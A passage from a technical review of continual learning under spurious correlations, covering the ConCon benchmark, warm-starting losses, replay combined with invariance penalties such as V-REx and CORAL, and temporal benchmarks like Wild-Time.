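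The buffer is also very small, with 100 images to represent the 12,000 from the first two tasks. GDUMB trains a new network from scratch on the buffer alone, so earlier weights cannot interfere, yet it scored only 50.4%. A hundred images are evidently too few for ResNet-18 to learn the rule. Busch and colleagues expect larger buffers to give results between those of replay and cumulative training, but they did not test any.

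BGS, with its balanced buffer, did no better than plain replay. Every positive image in a ConCon task has the task's cue and every negative image lacks it, so the task contains no rare counterexamples for BGS to store.

Progressive networks add a new subnetwork for each task and leave the old ones unchanged. They forgot almost nothing, but they scored 49.2% on unconfounded images because the three shortcuts they retained, one per task, do not combine into the true rule.

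### How much of the gap comes from the order of the cues

The cumulative result is the most surprising. In the last stage the network trains on all 18,000 images, the same data that joint training uses, but it scores 72.6% on the unconfounded images, 23.1 points lower than joint training. Researchers often treat cumulative training as the best that a continual learner can achieve.

Busch and colleagues ran a control to find out why. They shuffled the images of all three tasks, divided them into three random parts, and trained cumulatively on those. The network still continued from its earlier weights twice, but each part now contained all three cues in the same proportions. It reached 89.5%. By this measure, training in stages accounted for 6.2 points of the gap, and lining the stages up with the cues accounted for the other 16.9, almost three quarters. The standard deviations were 4.6 points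 for the shuffled runs and 5.8 for the ordinary cumulative ones, so the exact split is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the 16.9-point difference.

This control is an important addition to the paper. In the first version, Busch and colleagues compared cumulative training only with joint training and attributed the difference to sequential training, without separating the two harmful effects.

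The shuffled control also makes two other explanations unlikely. The first is training time. A cumulative network trains for longer than a joint one if every stage has the same number of passes through the data, but the shuffled network trains for just as long. The second is uneven exposure, since images from the first task appear in all three stages and those from the third in only one. That should have made the network most accurate on the first task, but its accuracy there was the lowest of the three, at 85.9%.

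The cumulative network finished with 99.7% accuracy on its training images but only 86% to 91% on new images from the same tasks, where the joint network scored 98% to 99%. The cumulative network also scored only 72.6% on the unconfounded images, where any rule that fits all three tasks should reach about 80%, so it had not found an alternative rule. It had probably memorised many of the training images that its shortcuts got wrong.

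A plausible explanation is that the network finishes the first stage with features that detect blue and few that describe shape. When contradictory images arrive, it may then lower its loss by memorising exceptions instead of learning the missing features. Busch and colleagues report the overfitting and think further study of it would help explain the gap, but they did not examine the network's features. Their general explanation is that continual learners keep only the information they need for current decisions. This fits replay with a small buffer better than cumulative training, which keeps all the data.

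Research on ordinary training gives this account some support. *Complexity Matters* (2024) varies how simple a spurious feature is and how strongly it correlates with the label. Simpler spurious features slowed learning of the core feature, and networks continued to represent the spurious features even after learning the core feature well. In ConCon, a blue object is much easier to detect than a combination of two shapes, one of which must also be small.

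### The cost of starting from trained weights

The smaller loss, 6.2 points, resembles a known effect that can occur without a spurious cue. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks on a random half of a data set and then on all of it. They compared these "warm-started" networks with networks trained on the full set from fresh random weights.

| Data set | ResNet-18, fresh start (%) | ResNet-18, warm start (%) | Logistic regression, fresh start (%) | Logistic regression, warm start (%) |
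|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0 | 74.4 | 33.8 | 33.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.4 | 35.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6 | 93.5 | 22.4 | 22.2 |

Both halves had the same distribution, and both kinds of network fitted their training data equally well. A few passes through the first half were enough to hurt performance. Logistic regression was almost unaffected, presumably because its loss has no separate minima where training could get stuck. These runs used the same optimiser and learning rate as the ConCon runs, so a drop of a few points from warm-starting alone is not surprising on ConCon.

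The size of this loss depends heavily on how the model is trained. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, divided image sets into four random parts and trained on them cumulatively, with a different optimiser and a learning rate that changed during training. With a new last layer fitted on all the data, cumulative training came within 0.9 points of joint training on both CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The gaps were 2.9 and 6.7 points for two methods that learn features without labels.

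Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, explain the damage as a failure to overwrite early features. Weights tend to grow during training, and an update of a given size then changes the network less. For a network whose output does not depend on the overall scale of its weights $\theta$, the learning rate $\eta$ of gradient descent has the effective value

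$$\tilde{\eta} = \frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|^2}.$$

Lyle and colleagues kept the weights from growing and raised the learning rate again when new data arrived. With both changes, the final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was the same whether the first stage used 10%, 50% or 100% of the images.

Other remedies also work in some cases. Ash and Adams multiply all the weights by a number below 1 and add a little noise before each new stage. They found that this closed the gap in several settings, but ordinary regularisation did not. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025), a penalty on large weights usually made small warm-started networks perform better than fresh ones, but it gave no advantage in a larger network. According to *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025), continued training with full access to old data can match retraining from scratch while using less computation.

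The 6.2 points are therefore probably avoidable. It is less clear whether the same remedies would recover the other 16.9. These experiments all add more data of the same kind, so what the network learned first is incomplete but not misleading. Ash and Adams point out that shrinking the weights largely preserves a network's existing predictions, which is useful on CIFAR-10 but on ConCon would preserve the blue rule, at least initially.

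*Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) provides the closest evidence on misleading early data. It trains networks on a full data set with some wrong labels, then on clean labels. The networks fitted the clean data almost perfectly, but the early errors still reduced test accuracy considerably. Early learning can therefore do lasting harm even when the first stage has plenty of images. However, wrong labels differ from a spurious cue, and nobody seems to have tried the warm-starting remedies on ConCon.

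A simpler option for a learner that has kept all its data is to discard its weights. On ConCon this would turn cumulative training into joint training and recover all 23.1 points, but it requires retraining from scratch.

### Would seeing the data together be enough?

Hess and colleagues discuss ConCon and suggest a broader explanation for such failures. They argue that a network finds features shared by several data sets only if it trains on them together. To test this, they saved a copy of a network after each stage and fitted a single final layer to the features of all the copies. This ensemble loses nothing it has learned, but it never trains its features on more than one part of the data at a time. On CIFAR-100 it reached 70.4%, compared with 74.3% for cumulative training.

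This explanation fits the progressive networks, which kept everything they learned on ConCon and still did not learn the rule. It also suggests that replay helps both by preventing forgetting and by putting old and new images in the same batch. On the ImageNet subset, replay did slightly better than the ensemble when it stored about 30% of each earlier part, and worse when it stored 3%.

In the last stage of cumulative training on ConCon, the network trains on all three tasks together but still falls short of finding the rule. Seeing the data together may be necessary for finding it, but was not enough for a network that had already learned the shortcuts.

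### Why the neuro-symbolic model is different

The gap almost disappears for the neuro-symbolic model, which scored 70.8% with joint training, 69.9% with cumulative training and 70.1% with shuffled tasks. The part of the model that recognises objects had already trained on the original CLEVR images, and Busch and colleagues trained only the part that classifies the list of objects. The classifier therefore had shape and size available from the start, and the first task could not prevent the model from learning to recognise them. This fits the idea that the order of the cues harms ResNet-18 by shaping the features it learns.

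A less favourable reading is that the model had less accuracy to lose, since it reached only 80.3% even when trained on unconfounded images. Its joint result is also below the roughly 80% that a rule fitting all the strict tasks should achieve, so it never fully learned the rule under any schedule. A better comparison would give ResNet-18 good features in advance and train only its last layers, but the paper does not include this experiment.

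### Photographs, and what remains untested

Busch and colleagues also looked for the gap in ImageNet photographs. They chose six classes with typical colours and introduced them two at a time, starting with arctic foxes and jellyfish. Joint training reached 91.7% and cumulative training 89.3%. In a larger test with 24 ImageNet classes merged into six, the average gap was 5.6 points.

These results are much weaker evidence about spurious cues. Neither test had a shuffled control, and Ash and Adams found losses of 3.6 and 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with random halves, so warm-starting alone could explain both gaps. No test set separated colour from class either, so we can't tell whether the cumulative networks relied on colour more than the joint ones did.

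None of the methods that Busch and colleagues tested on ConCon uses an invariance penalty. On the strict data, such a penalty could detect reliance on blue. Blue predicts the label perfectly in the first task but is useless in the other two, so no classifier based on blue alone is optimal in all three. Joint ERM already comes within about a point of the best achievable accuracy, so a penalty could improve joint training only slightly. It might help more in the second stage of cumulative training, when the network has just learned the blue rule and the first contradictory images arrive. Hess and colleagues ran their experiments on other data, and there seem to be no later ConCon results that test this.

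## Replay with invariance penalties: five methods tested on six datasets

An invariance penalty needs data from several environments in the same update. A replay buffer can supply this data if each stored example keeps a label for its environment. Pascal Janetzky, Tobias Schlagenhauf and Stefan Feuerriegel build five methods on this idea in *Continual Learning of Domain-Invariant Representations* (2026) and test them on environments not used in training. Their best method averaged 64.7% over six data sets, compared with 62.8% for the best replay baseline. One data set accounts for most of that lead, and the invariance penalties may not have produced it.

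### Five penalties

All five methods adapt a technique from joint training. In the formulas below, $m$ is the number of environments and a bar marks an average over them.

V-REx, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced, penalises differences in risk:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_e \big(R^e - \bar R\big)^2.$$

A network that relies on a cue has a higher loss in environments where the cue is weaker. But losses also differ when the label is noisier in one environment. In the regression from the first section, the rule that uses only the cause $X_1$ has a squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so V-REx penalises it even though it is invariant. V-REx did poorly on problems of this kind, where IRM succeeds.

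Fishr compares gradients. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, compute the gradient of the loss on each example separately, take the variance $v_e$ of these gradients within each environment, and penalise

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_e \|v_e - \bar v\|^2.$$

CORAL compares the features themselves, through their mean $\mu_e$ and covariance matrix $C_e$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_e \Big(\|\mu_e - \bar\mu\|^2 + \|C_e - \bar C\|_F^2\Big).$$

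*Deep CORAL* (2016) developed this kind of matching to adapt networks to unlabelled data, so the penalty does not use labels.

MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) compares the averages of many random non-linear functions of the features, so it can detect differences between distributions that have the same mean and covariance.

ANDMask updates a weight only if its gradient has the same sign in enough environments, instead of adding a penalty. In *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020) give the example of two second-hand chess books, one with red arrows marking the solutions and one with handwritten answers. A network trained on both books can learn both shortcuts, because averaging the gradients keeps whatever helps with either book.

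### What the penalties detect in Colored MNIST

These techniques respond very differently to a colour shortcut. Suppose a network uses only colour, coded as 1 or −1, with the logit of 1.73 that best fits the 80% and 90% environments combined. The table compares this network with one that uses only shape.

| Technique | What it compares | Colour, 80% environment | Colour, 90% environment | Shape, both environments |
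|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx | Average loss | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Fishr | Variance of the gradient | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| CORAL | Mean and variance of the feature | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| MMD | Distribution of the feature | Half 1, half −1 | Half 1, half −1 | Half 1, half −1 |
| ANDMask | Sign of the gradient | Positive | Negative | Zero |

CORAL and MMD do not penalise a network for using colour alone, because red and green are equally common in both environments and only their relation to the label changes. If the network uses both colour and shape, their covariance is 0.3 in one environment and 0.4 in the other, and CORAL penalises the difference. But the network can remove that difference by dropping either cue, and colour predicts the training labels better than shape does.

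ANDMask acts too late to stop the model from relying on colour. The gradients from both environments push the colour logit up until it reaches about 1.39. The gradient from the 80% environment then starts to push it down, so the mask freezes it. The shape logit never exceeds about 1.10, so colour still determines the prediction for every image on which the two cues disagree.

Only V-REx and Fishr could get a learner to rely on shape instead of colour here. Under joint training, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy with colour reversed, compared with 17.1% for ERM, but it used settings that earlier researchers had tuned on test data. With settings chosen on the training environments, V-REx averaged 52.1% across the three environments and ERM averaged 52.0%.

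### Storing a summary of each environment

Janetzky and colleagues first try a simple version that stores no examples. After each environment, the learner saves the relevant statistic, such as the average loss or the feature covariance. In later environments, it penalises differences between the current statistic and the saved ones.

For V-REx, let $\bar r$ be the average of the saved losses. The gradient in the current environment $s$ is then

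$$\big[1 + 2\lambda\,(R^s - \bar r)\big]\,\nabla R^s.$$

A saved loss is a fixed number, so it has no gradient. It can only change the size or sign of the current environment's gradient. It stays the same even if the network now gets every old example wrong.

On Colored MNIST, a colour rule can easily satisfy this penalty. If the 80% environment comes first, the colour rule's saved loss is 0.500. The learner can match that loss in the 90% environment without using shape, by lowering its colour logit to 0.59 (64% confidence). In the opposite order, the saved loss is 0.325. The best colour rule's loss of 0.500 is closer to this target than the shape rule's 0.562, so the penalty is smaller for the colour rule.

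The measured benefits were small. Plain fine-tuning averaged 38.0% over three of the data sets. The simple versions of V-REx, Fishr and CORAL improved on this average by 2.4, 1.1 and 3.5 points, the simple version of MMD matched it, and ANDMask fell 19.7 points below it. ANDMask scored 0.5% on a problem with 200 classes and 49.5% on one with two, about what guessing would give, so it had learned nothing on either. It saves the average gradient from the end of each environment, when gradients are small and their signs are mostly noise. The saved signs also soon become outdated as the weights change.

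### Recomputing the penalty on replayed examples

The full version keeps real examples in a buffer with a separate partition for each environment. Each update uses one batch from the current environment and further batches from the partitions. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{replay}}(\theta) + \lambda\, P(\theta) + \beta\, A(\theta).$$

$L_{\text{replay}}$ is the average loss on all these batches. $P$ is one of the penalties above, recomputed with the current network, except that ANDMask applies its mask instead. The alignment term $A$ limits how far the statistics or outputs for each old environment drift from their earlier values. For Fishr, CORAL and MMD, it compares the statistic on replayed examples with the one saved when training on that environment ended. For V-REx and ANDMask, it compares the network's current outputs on replayed examples with its earlier outputs on the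 same examples.

As *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) shows, the gradient of the average loss plus the V-REx penalty is a weighted sum:

$$\sum_e \frac{1}{m}\big[1 + 2\lambda\,(R^e - \bar R)\big]\,\nabla R^e.$$

Suppose the 80% environment is current, the buffer holds images from the 90% one, and the network uses colour with a logit of 1.73 and no shape. With $\lambda = 100$ and no alignment, one update goes as follows:

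1. The losses are 0.509 on the current batch and 0.336 on the replayed one, so their average is 0.423.
2. The formula gives the current environment a weight of 9.2 and the replayed one a weight of −8.2.
3. For the colour logit, the two gradients are 0.05 and −0.05, and their weighted sum is 0.87.
4. For the shape logit, the gradients are −0.145 and −0.110, and their weighted sum is −0.43.
5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the colour logit falls from 1.73 to 1.65 and the shape logit rises from 0 to 0.04.

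Plain replay would also start to use shape, but it would leave the colour logit unchanged because the two colour gradients cancel. The difference comes from the negative weight, which allows the loss on the replayed images to rise if that brings the two losses closer together. This requires a gradient on those images.

In this example, the shape rule scores better than every colour-only rule once $\lambda$ exceeds about 45. Janetzky and colleagues searched values from 0.1 to 100,000, so their range includes penalties strong enough to favour the shape rule here.

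However, the alignment term can work against the penalty. In the first environment, the learner has no other environment for comparison, so on Colored MNIST it would learn colour, and its saved outputs would follow colour too. Replacing a colour logit of 2.20 with a shape logit of 1.10 changes those outputs by a mean square of 4.1, but raises the ordinary loss, averaged over the two environments, by only about 0.13. The search for V-REx used alignment weights between 1 and 1,000. At those weights, the alignment term would strongly discourage the switch from colour to shape unless $\lambda$ were very large.

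### Six data sets with an unseen environment

| Data set | Training environments, in order | Unseen environment |
|---|---|---|
| RotatedMNIST | Digits rotated by 0, 15, 30 and 45 degrees | Digits rotated by 75 degrees |
| CIFAR10C | Clean photographs, then six pairs of corruptions such as frost and fog | Other corruptions, such as JPEG compression |
| TinyImageNetC | The same idea with 200 classes | Other corruptions |
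| WM811K (faults on silicon wafers) | Four groups of production lots | A fifth group |
| Covertype (forest types) | Three wilderness areas | A fourth area |
| Camelyon17 (tumours in tissue images) | Four hospitals | A fifth hospital |

Janetzky and colleagues tried 20 random settings for each method in each run and chose among them using held-out data from the training environments. This is fairer than the sequential Colored MNIST experiment, where the settings were chosen using the test environment. The buffer held 1,000 examples for RotatedMNIST and Covertype and 5,000 for the other four datasets.

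The table gives results on the unseen environment, averaged over three runs. The scores are accuracies in per cent, except for WM811K, which uses macro F1, a measure that counts rare and common faults equally. ER-ACE and STAR are replay methods without an invariance penalty. The joint reference is URM, a method that had all the training environments from the start. The last column is calculated from the others.

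| Method | Rotated-MNIST | CIFAR10C | TinyImage-NetC | WM811K | Covertype | Camelyon17 | Average | Average without Covertype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 39.5 | 66.3 | 18.5 | 82.8 | 8.1 | 86.9 | 50.4 | 58.8 |
| EWC | 42.5 | 66.7 | 20.1 | 84.2 | 8.0 | 90.7 | 52.0 | 60.8 |
| STAR | 67.4 | 69.5 | 25.6 | 85.1 | 38.3 | 86.9 | 62.1 | 66.9 |
| ER-ACE | 67.5 | 66.9 | 29.0 | 85.4 | 37.7 | 90.3 | 62.8 | 67.8 |
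| V-REx with replay | 70.2 | 67.2 | 26.3 | 84.1 | 40.8 | 91.5 | 63.4 | 67.9 |
| Fishr with replay | 68.6 | 64.2 | 29.0 | 83.6 | 27.0 | 89.7 | 60.3 | 67.0 |
| CORAL with replay | 72.8 | 68.5 | 25.0 | 84.8 | 45.2 | 91.7 | 64.7 | 68.6 |
| MMD with replay | 70.7 | 69.0 | 25.8 | 85.5 | 37.6 | 90.1 | 63.1 | 68.2 |
| ANDMask with replay | 71.4 | 64.7 | 11.8 | 84.6 | 43.7 | 89.1 | 60.9 | 64.3 |
| Joint reference | 81.3 | 70.6 | 31.8 | 91.3 | – | 93.1 | – | 73.6 |

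Two of the five new methods, Fishr and ANDMask, average less than both ER-ACE and STAR, although Janetzky and colleagues write that their methods consistently outperform existing ones. The five new methods average 62.5%, slightly below ER-ACE. Picking the best of the five after seeing the results also makes the new approach more likely to come out ahead by luck.

CORAL's lead over ER-ACE averages 1.9 points across the six data sets, but less than one point if Covertype is excluded. On Covertype, CORAL's standard error was 3.9 points over three runs, and plots show its accuracy varying by roughly 30 points as the weights $\lambda$ and $\beta$ change. CORAL was also 5.3 points ahead on RotatedMNIST. On the remaining four data sets, ER-ACE was ahead by an average of 0.4 points.

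Replay itself made a much larger difference. Excluding Covertype, fine-tuning is 14.8 points below the joint reference. ER-ACE recovers 9.0 of those points and CORAL 9.8. The table doesn't include jointly trained versions of CORAL or plain ERM, so CORAL's remaining five-point gap could come from training in sequence, from differences between URM and CORAL, or both.

ANDMask probably scored 11.8% on TinyImageNetC because it learned poorly during training, rather than because it relied on a spurious cue. Its accuracy on the training environments was also low, at 36.3%, compared with 87.3% for ER-ACE. Ramé and colleagues mention that the mask can create "dead zones", where gradients from different environments conflict for so many weights that training gets stuck. *SAND-mask* (2021) tries to reduce this problem with a mask that also accounts for the size of the gradients.

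### Alignment may matter more than the penalty

In one ablation, Janetzky and colleagues removed the alignment term but kept the invariance penalties. The figures are percentage accuracies averaged over RotatedMNIST and Covertype.

| Technique | Penalty only | Penalty and alignment |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 49.7 | 55.5 |
| Fishr | 56.1 | 47.8 |
| CORAL | 53.5 | 59.0 |
| MMD | 52.0 | 54.2 |
| ANDMask | 52.5 | 57.6 |

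ER-ACE scored 52.6% on the same two datasets. The five methods averaged 52.8% with the penalty alone, so for most of them the penalty added little or nothing to replay. Adding alignment improved four of the methods. Fishr did better without alignment and was the only method whose penalty gave a clear gain by itself.

Janetzky and colleagues did not run the opposite ablation, alignment without the penalty. They argue that removing the penalty would leave no statistics to align, and they treat ER-ACE as the closest substitute. But the alignment terms for V-REx and ANDMask require only the network's earlier outputs, which exist without any penalty. DER++, the replay method from the bias-transfer experiments, also matches stored outputs, but they did not include it as a baseline. Alignment may therefore help because it preserves old behaviour, as ordinary continual learning methods do, rather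 than because it makes features invariant.

A second ablation replaced the saved statistics with ones recalculated from the buffer after each environment. This lowered CORAL's average over five datasets from 72.6% to 67.5% and V-REx's from 70.8% to 67.7%. The original values therefore seem useful as fixed reference points, perhaps because they come from all of an environment's data rather than just the stored part.

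### Smaller buffers and other test environments

V-REx lost the least accuracy when the replay buffer was made smaller. Its average accuracy on RotatedMNIST, CIFAR10C and Covertype was 59.4% with the full buffer, 57.5% with half and 58.4% with a quarter. The best replay baseline scored 58.4%, 53.8% and 54.8%. The penalty might help more when few examples are stored, though much of the advantage came from RotatedMNIST, where V-REx's standard error reached 8.1 points with the smallest buffer.

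CORAL lost its advantage on Covertype in the same test. Its accuracy there fell from 45.2% to about 37.5% with either smaller buffer, level with the replay baselines. (The columns for Covertype and CIFAR10C appear to be swapped in the paper's tables for these runs.)

The ranking also changed when Janetzky and colleagues chose different test environments for these three data sets. ANDMask came first with 59.8%, followed by the replay baseline FDR with 59.3%. CORAL scored 57.9%, just below ER-ACE at 58.1%. On Covertype, plain fine-tuning beat every other method.

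Apart from these changes, each data set had only one order of training environments. ConCon showed that the order of the cues can matter a great deal. *Forget Less, Count Better* (2022) trained crowd-counting networks on one data set after another and found that performance on an unseen data set also varied with the order.

### Better accuracy and causal features

Janetzky and colleagues say that nearly all methods did well enough on the training environments, so the better results elsewhere must come from learning the underlying causal mechanisms. This does not follow, because regularisation, more varied batches and alignment with earlier outputs can all improve accuracy in a new environment without separating causes from other features.

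The Covertype results come closest to showing that a network gave up a spurious cue. CORAL scored 63.2% on the training areas and 45.2% on the new area, while ER-ACE scored 81.5% and 37.7%. A network that had dropped such a cue should score lower in training and higher elsewhere, as CORAL did. But Fishr had the same training accuracy as CORAL and reached only 27.0% in the new area. Fine-tuning scored 8.1% there, about half of what guessing among six equally common classes would give, so some cues probably reversed, though nobody has identified which ones.

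The other data sets mostly test what Ramé and colleagues call diversity shift, where the new inputs simply look different, rather than correlation shift, where a cue's relation to the label changes. In RotatedMNIST, for example, the angle of a digit does not reveal which digit it is, so a network that fails at 75 degrees has not necessarily learned a shortcut. CORAL and MMD may do well here because they match feature distributions, which suits diversity shift, although they would miss the colour rule in Colored MNIST.

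Janetzky and colleagues did not run a sequential Colored MNIST experiment with a partitioned buffer, which would be a more direct test, particularly for V-REx and Fishr. They also did not include IRMv1 among their penalties, though it would fit easily into their objective because it needs only a batch from each environment. The online version of IRM that Javed and colleagues tested with replay failed, but it lacked the environment labels that a partitioned buffer provides.

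The new methods showed no advantage on measures of forgetting either. Nearly every method, including fine-tuning, had a positive score for backward transfer, meaning later training improved accuracy on earlier environments. Fine-tuning gained 11.3 points on average, more than any of the five new methods. If these scores are right, replay raised accuracy on unseen environments in a setting with little forgetting to prevent. This fits what Hess and colleagues suggest, that replay also helps by putting data from different sources in the same batch.

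### Earlier and parallel work

Janetzky and colleagues describe their work as the first to develop methods for domain-invariant representations in continual learning. The continual IRM methods of 2023, which the paper does not cite, and the sequential information bottleneck had the same aim. *Forget Less, Count Better* had already tested sequentially trained models on an unseen data set. *Deja Vu* and *Complementary Domain Adaptation and Generalization for Unsupervised Continual Domain Shift Learning* (2023) also aimed for good performance on future environments, although they adapted to unlabelled data. The newer contribution is the comparison of five penalties in one replay framework on realistic data.

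Other recent work often partitions the buffer, usually to keep one environment from crowding out the rest. *Mind the Context* (2026) trains a robot to choose socially appropriate actions and draws equal numbers of stored examples from each past environment. *Towards Modality-Agnostic Continual Domain-Incremental Brain Lesion Segmentation* (2026) gives each earlier collection of brain scans about the same share of a fixed buffer. Such systems already have the environment labels an invariance penalty would need.

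When labels are missing, Janetzky and colleagues suggest constructing artificial boundaries between environments. Privacy is harder to address, because their full method stores up to 5,000 examples, and the hospitals and factories they cite as motivation may not be able to keep their data. *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning* (2026) points out that replay cannot be used where past images must be deleted. Janetzky and colleagues' version without stored examples would be allowed there, but it barely improved on fine-tuning.

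Other recent methods try to generalise without a penalty on replayed examples. In *Domain Generalizable Continual Learning*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) study tasks that each bring new classes from a single environment, such as one style of drawing, and test every class in all the styles. Most existing methods did much worse on combinations of class and style that were absent from training, and several advanced methods did worse than simpler ones. Yan and colleagues' method stores the distributions of features from a pretrained network, separates object information from style information, and recombines the two to represent unseen combinations. Adding it to existing methods improved their performance. But it assumes that the network can separate object from style, a distinction that a spurious cue obscures.

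*TestDG* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem after deployment. The method keeps adapting a model to unlabelled test data, using stored prototypes of earlier test environments to look for features they share with the current one. It achieved the best results on three of four standard benchmarks. Without labels, such a method cannot directly check whether a feature's relation to the label has changed.

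## Data ordered by time: how plain risk minimisation compares

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted a spurious cue or chose the order of the environments. Real records come in calendar order, usually change gradually, and have no labels marking which features are spurious. ERM is hard to beat on such data. Methods that look for invariant features have mostly done worse than ERM, and several of the methods that did better than ERM adapt to the changes instead of ignoring them.

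### The Wild-Time benchmark

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, assembled six prediction tasks from five data sets and split each at a fixed date.

| Task | Prediction | Training years | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | Gender, from US school portraits | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 |
| FMoW-Time | Land use, from satellite images | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 |
| Readmission | Return to hospital within 15 days, from diagnosis and treatment codes | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 |
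| Mortality | Death in hospital, from the same codes | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 |
| HuffPost | News category, from headlines | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 |
| arXiv | Subject area, from titles of research papers | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 |

They tried several dates for each split and kept the one where ERM's accuracy dropped most, which if anything puts ERM at a disadvantage.

IRM needs separate environments, but two neighbouring years may have the same distribution. Yao and colleagues therefore slid a window of $L$ time steps along the $T$ steps of the training period and treated each of the $T-L+1$ positions as an environment. With seven years and a three-year window, the first environment is years 1 to 3 and the second is years 2 to 4. They did the same for CORAL and Group DRO, and added a "T" to the names of the adapted methods.

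ERM and these invariance methods had access to all the training years, while the continual learners trained on the years in order. The continual learners included plain fine-tuning, EWC and A-GEM, a version of GEM that needs less computation and here had a memory of 1,000 examples.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for mortality, where the score is the area under the ROC curve and guessing gives 50. The first column of scores is for new examples from the training years, and the others are for the later years.

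| Task | ERM, training years | ERM | IRM-T | CORAL-T | Fine-tuning | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 98.0 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 77.5 | 82.0 | 80.1 |
| FMoW-Time | 58.1 | 54.1 | 45.0 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 44.0 |
| Readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 56.5 | 57.3 | 62.2 | 66.4 |
| Mortality | 90.9 | 72.9 | 76.2 | 78.0 | 63.4 | 62.1 |
| HuffPost | 79.4 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 69.6 | 69.4 |
| arXiv | 53.8 | 45.9 | 35.8 | 42.3 | 50.3 | 50.4 |

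IRM-T beat ERM on Yearbook and mortality, but by less than the standard deviation over three runs. It scored nine points below ERM on satellite images and ten points below on paper titles, and these gaps were much larger than the variation between runs. ERM averaged 64.0 over the six tasks. Only LISA, which trains on blends of examples that share a label, averaged higher, at 64.5.

This was not a strong test of IRM. Yao and colleagues set the penalty weight $\lambda$ to 1 on every data set, but in the colour example it has to reach about 20 before shape beats colour. Overlapping windows also make the environments more alike. Using separate windows raised IRM's accuracy to 49.7% on satellite images and 38.9% on paper titles, still well below ERM, and lowered its scores on the other four tasks.

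Fine-tuning beat ERM by more than four points on paper titles, probably because the relation between a title's words and the paper's subject changes over time. "Neural network attack" was once used mostly in computer security and later became common in machine learning. An invariant predictor would have to ignore the phrase, and ERM averages its old and new uses, but fine-tuning favours the recent one. Yao and colleagues' results show that continual learners did better than invariance methods on paper titles and readmission, although they write that continual learners did worse on every task except Yearbook.

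They also checked whether the later examples were simply harder. Adding data from the later years to the training set raised ERM's accuracy on those years to 94.6% on Yearbook and 52.1% on paper titles, so most of the drop on those two tasks came from the change in distribution. On readmission, accuracy fell to 57.2%, which makes that task poor evidence about change over time.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

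Later tests of the same invariance methods agree with the 2022 Wild-Time results. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, updated models year by year on four of the data sets and tested each model on the following three to ten years. ERM used all the data up to that point, which is a form of cumulative training. Fine-tuning started from the previous weights and used only the newest year. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

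| Method | Yearbook | HuffPost | arXiv | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative ERM | 92.1 | 69.4 | 42.8 | 32.8 |
| IRM | 90.2 | 68.3 | 39.4 | 30.5 |
| CORAL | 88.6 | 68.7 | 41.7 | 31.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.4 | 67.6 | 40.6 | 30.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |

ERM beat all three invariance methods on all four data sets. Fine-tuning beat ERM on three of them and was half a point behind on the fourth. IRM again had a penalty weight of 1, which weakens these results as it did the earlier ones.

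Madaan and colleagues also tried to predict future weights by continuing the line between the two latest sets of weights. This did worse than using the latest model unchanged. On news summaries, the best step along the line was sometimes backwards.

Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, had much more success with a related idea. They start from a pretrained model and write the update to a weight matrix at time $t$ as

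$$\Delta W(t) = B\,F_t\,A.$$

Only the small matrix $F_t$ changes over time, while the matrices $B$ and $A$ stay the same. In the main version, $F_t = \exp(tM)$ for a learned matrix $M$, so the method can calculate an update for a future date. It ranked first in 14 of 15 settings against eight other methods, including ERM and incremental fine-tuning, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The data sets included Yearbook, HuffPost and arXiv.

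ERM is therefore no longer the best choice when changes are predictable. But this method outperforms ERM by predicting how the relation between input and label will change, whereas IRM discards features whose relation to the label changes. Cai and colleagues did not include IRM in the comparison.

A drop in accuracy over time can also overstate how badly a model copes with change. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) divides a model's accuracy on later years by the accuracy of models trained on those years. For one method on Yearbook, accuracy fell from about 99% to 77% around 1970, but the ratio was still about 90%. Models trained on the later years must therefore have reached only about 86%, so more than half of the 22-point drop came from harder data. In the paper's tests, ERM trained on single years again beat CORAL, by about four points on Yearbook and one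 point on satellite images.

### Environments that arrive in rounds

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, give a theoretical reason why ERM is hard to beat. They describe a game that starts from a fixed set of environments with risks $R^e$. Each round $t$ has three steps:

1. The learner chooses the parameters $\beta_t$ of its predictor.
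2. An adversary gives each environment a weight $\lambda_{t,e}$, and the weights add up to 1.
3. The learner's loss is $f_t(\beta_t) = \sum_e \lambda_{t,e} R^e(\beta_t)$.

The learner tries to keep its regret low over $T$ rounds:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\beta_t) - \min_\beta \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\beta).$$

This is its total loss minus that of the best single predictor, chosen with hindsight.

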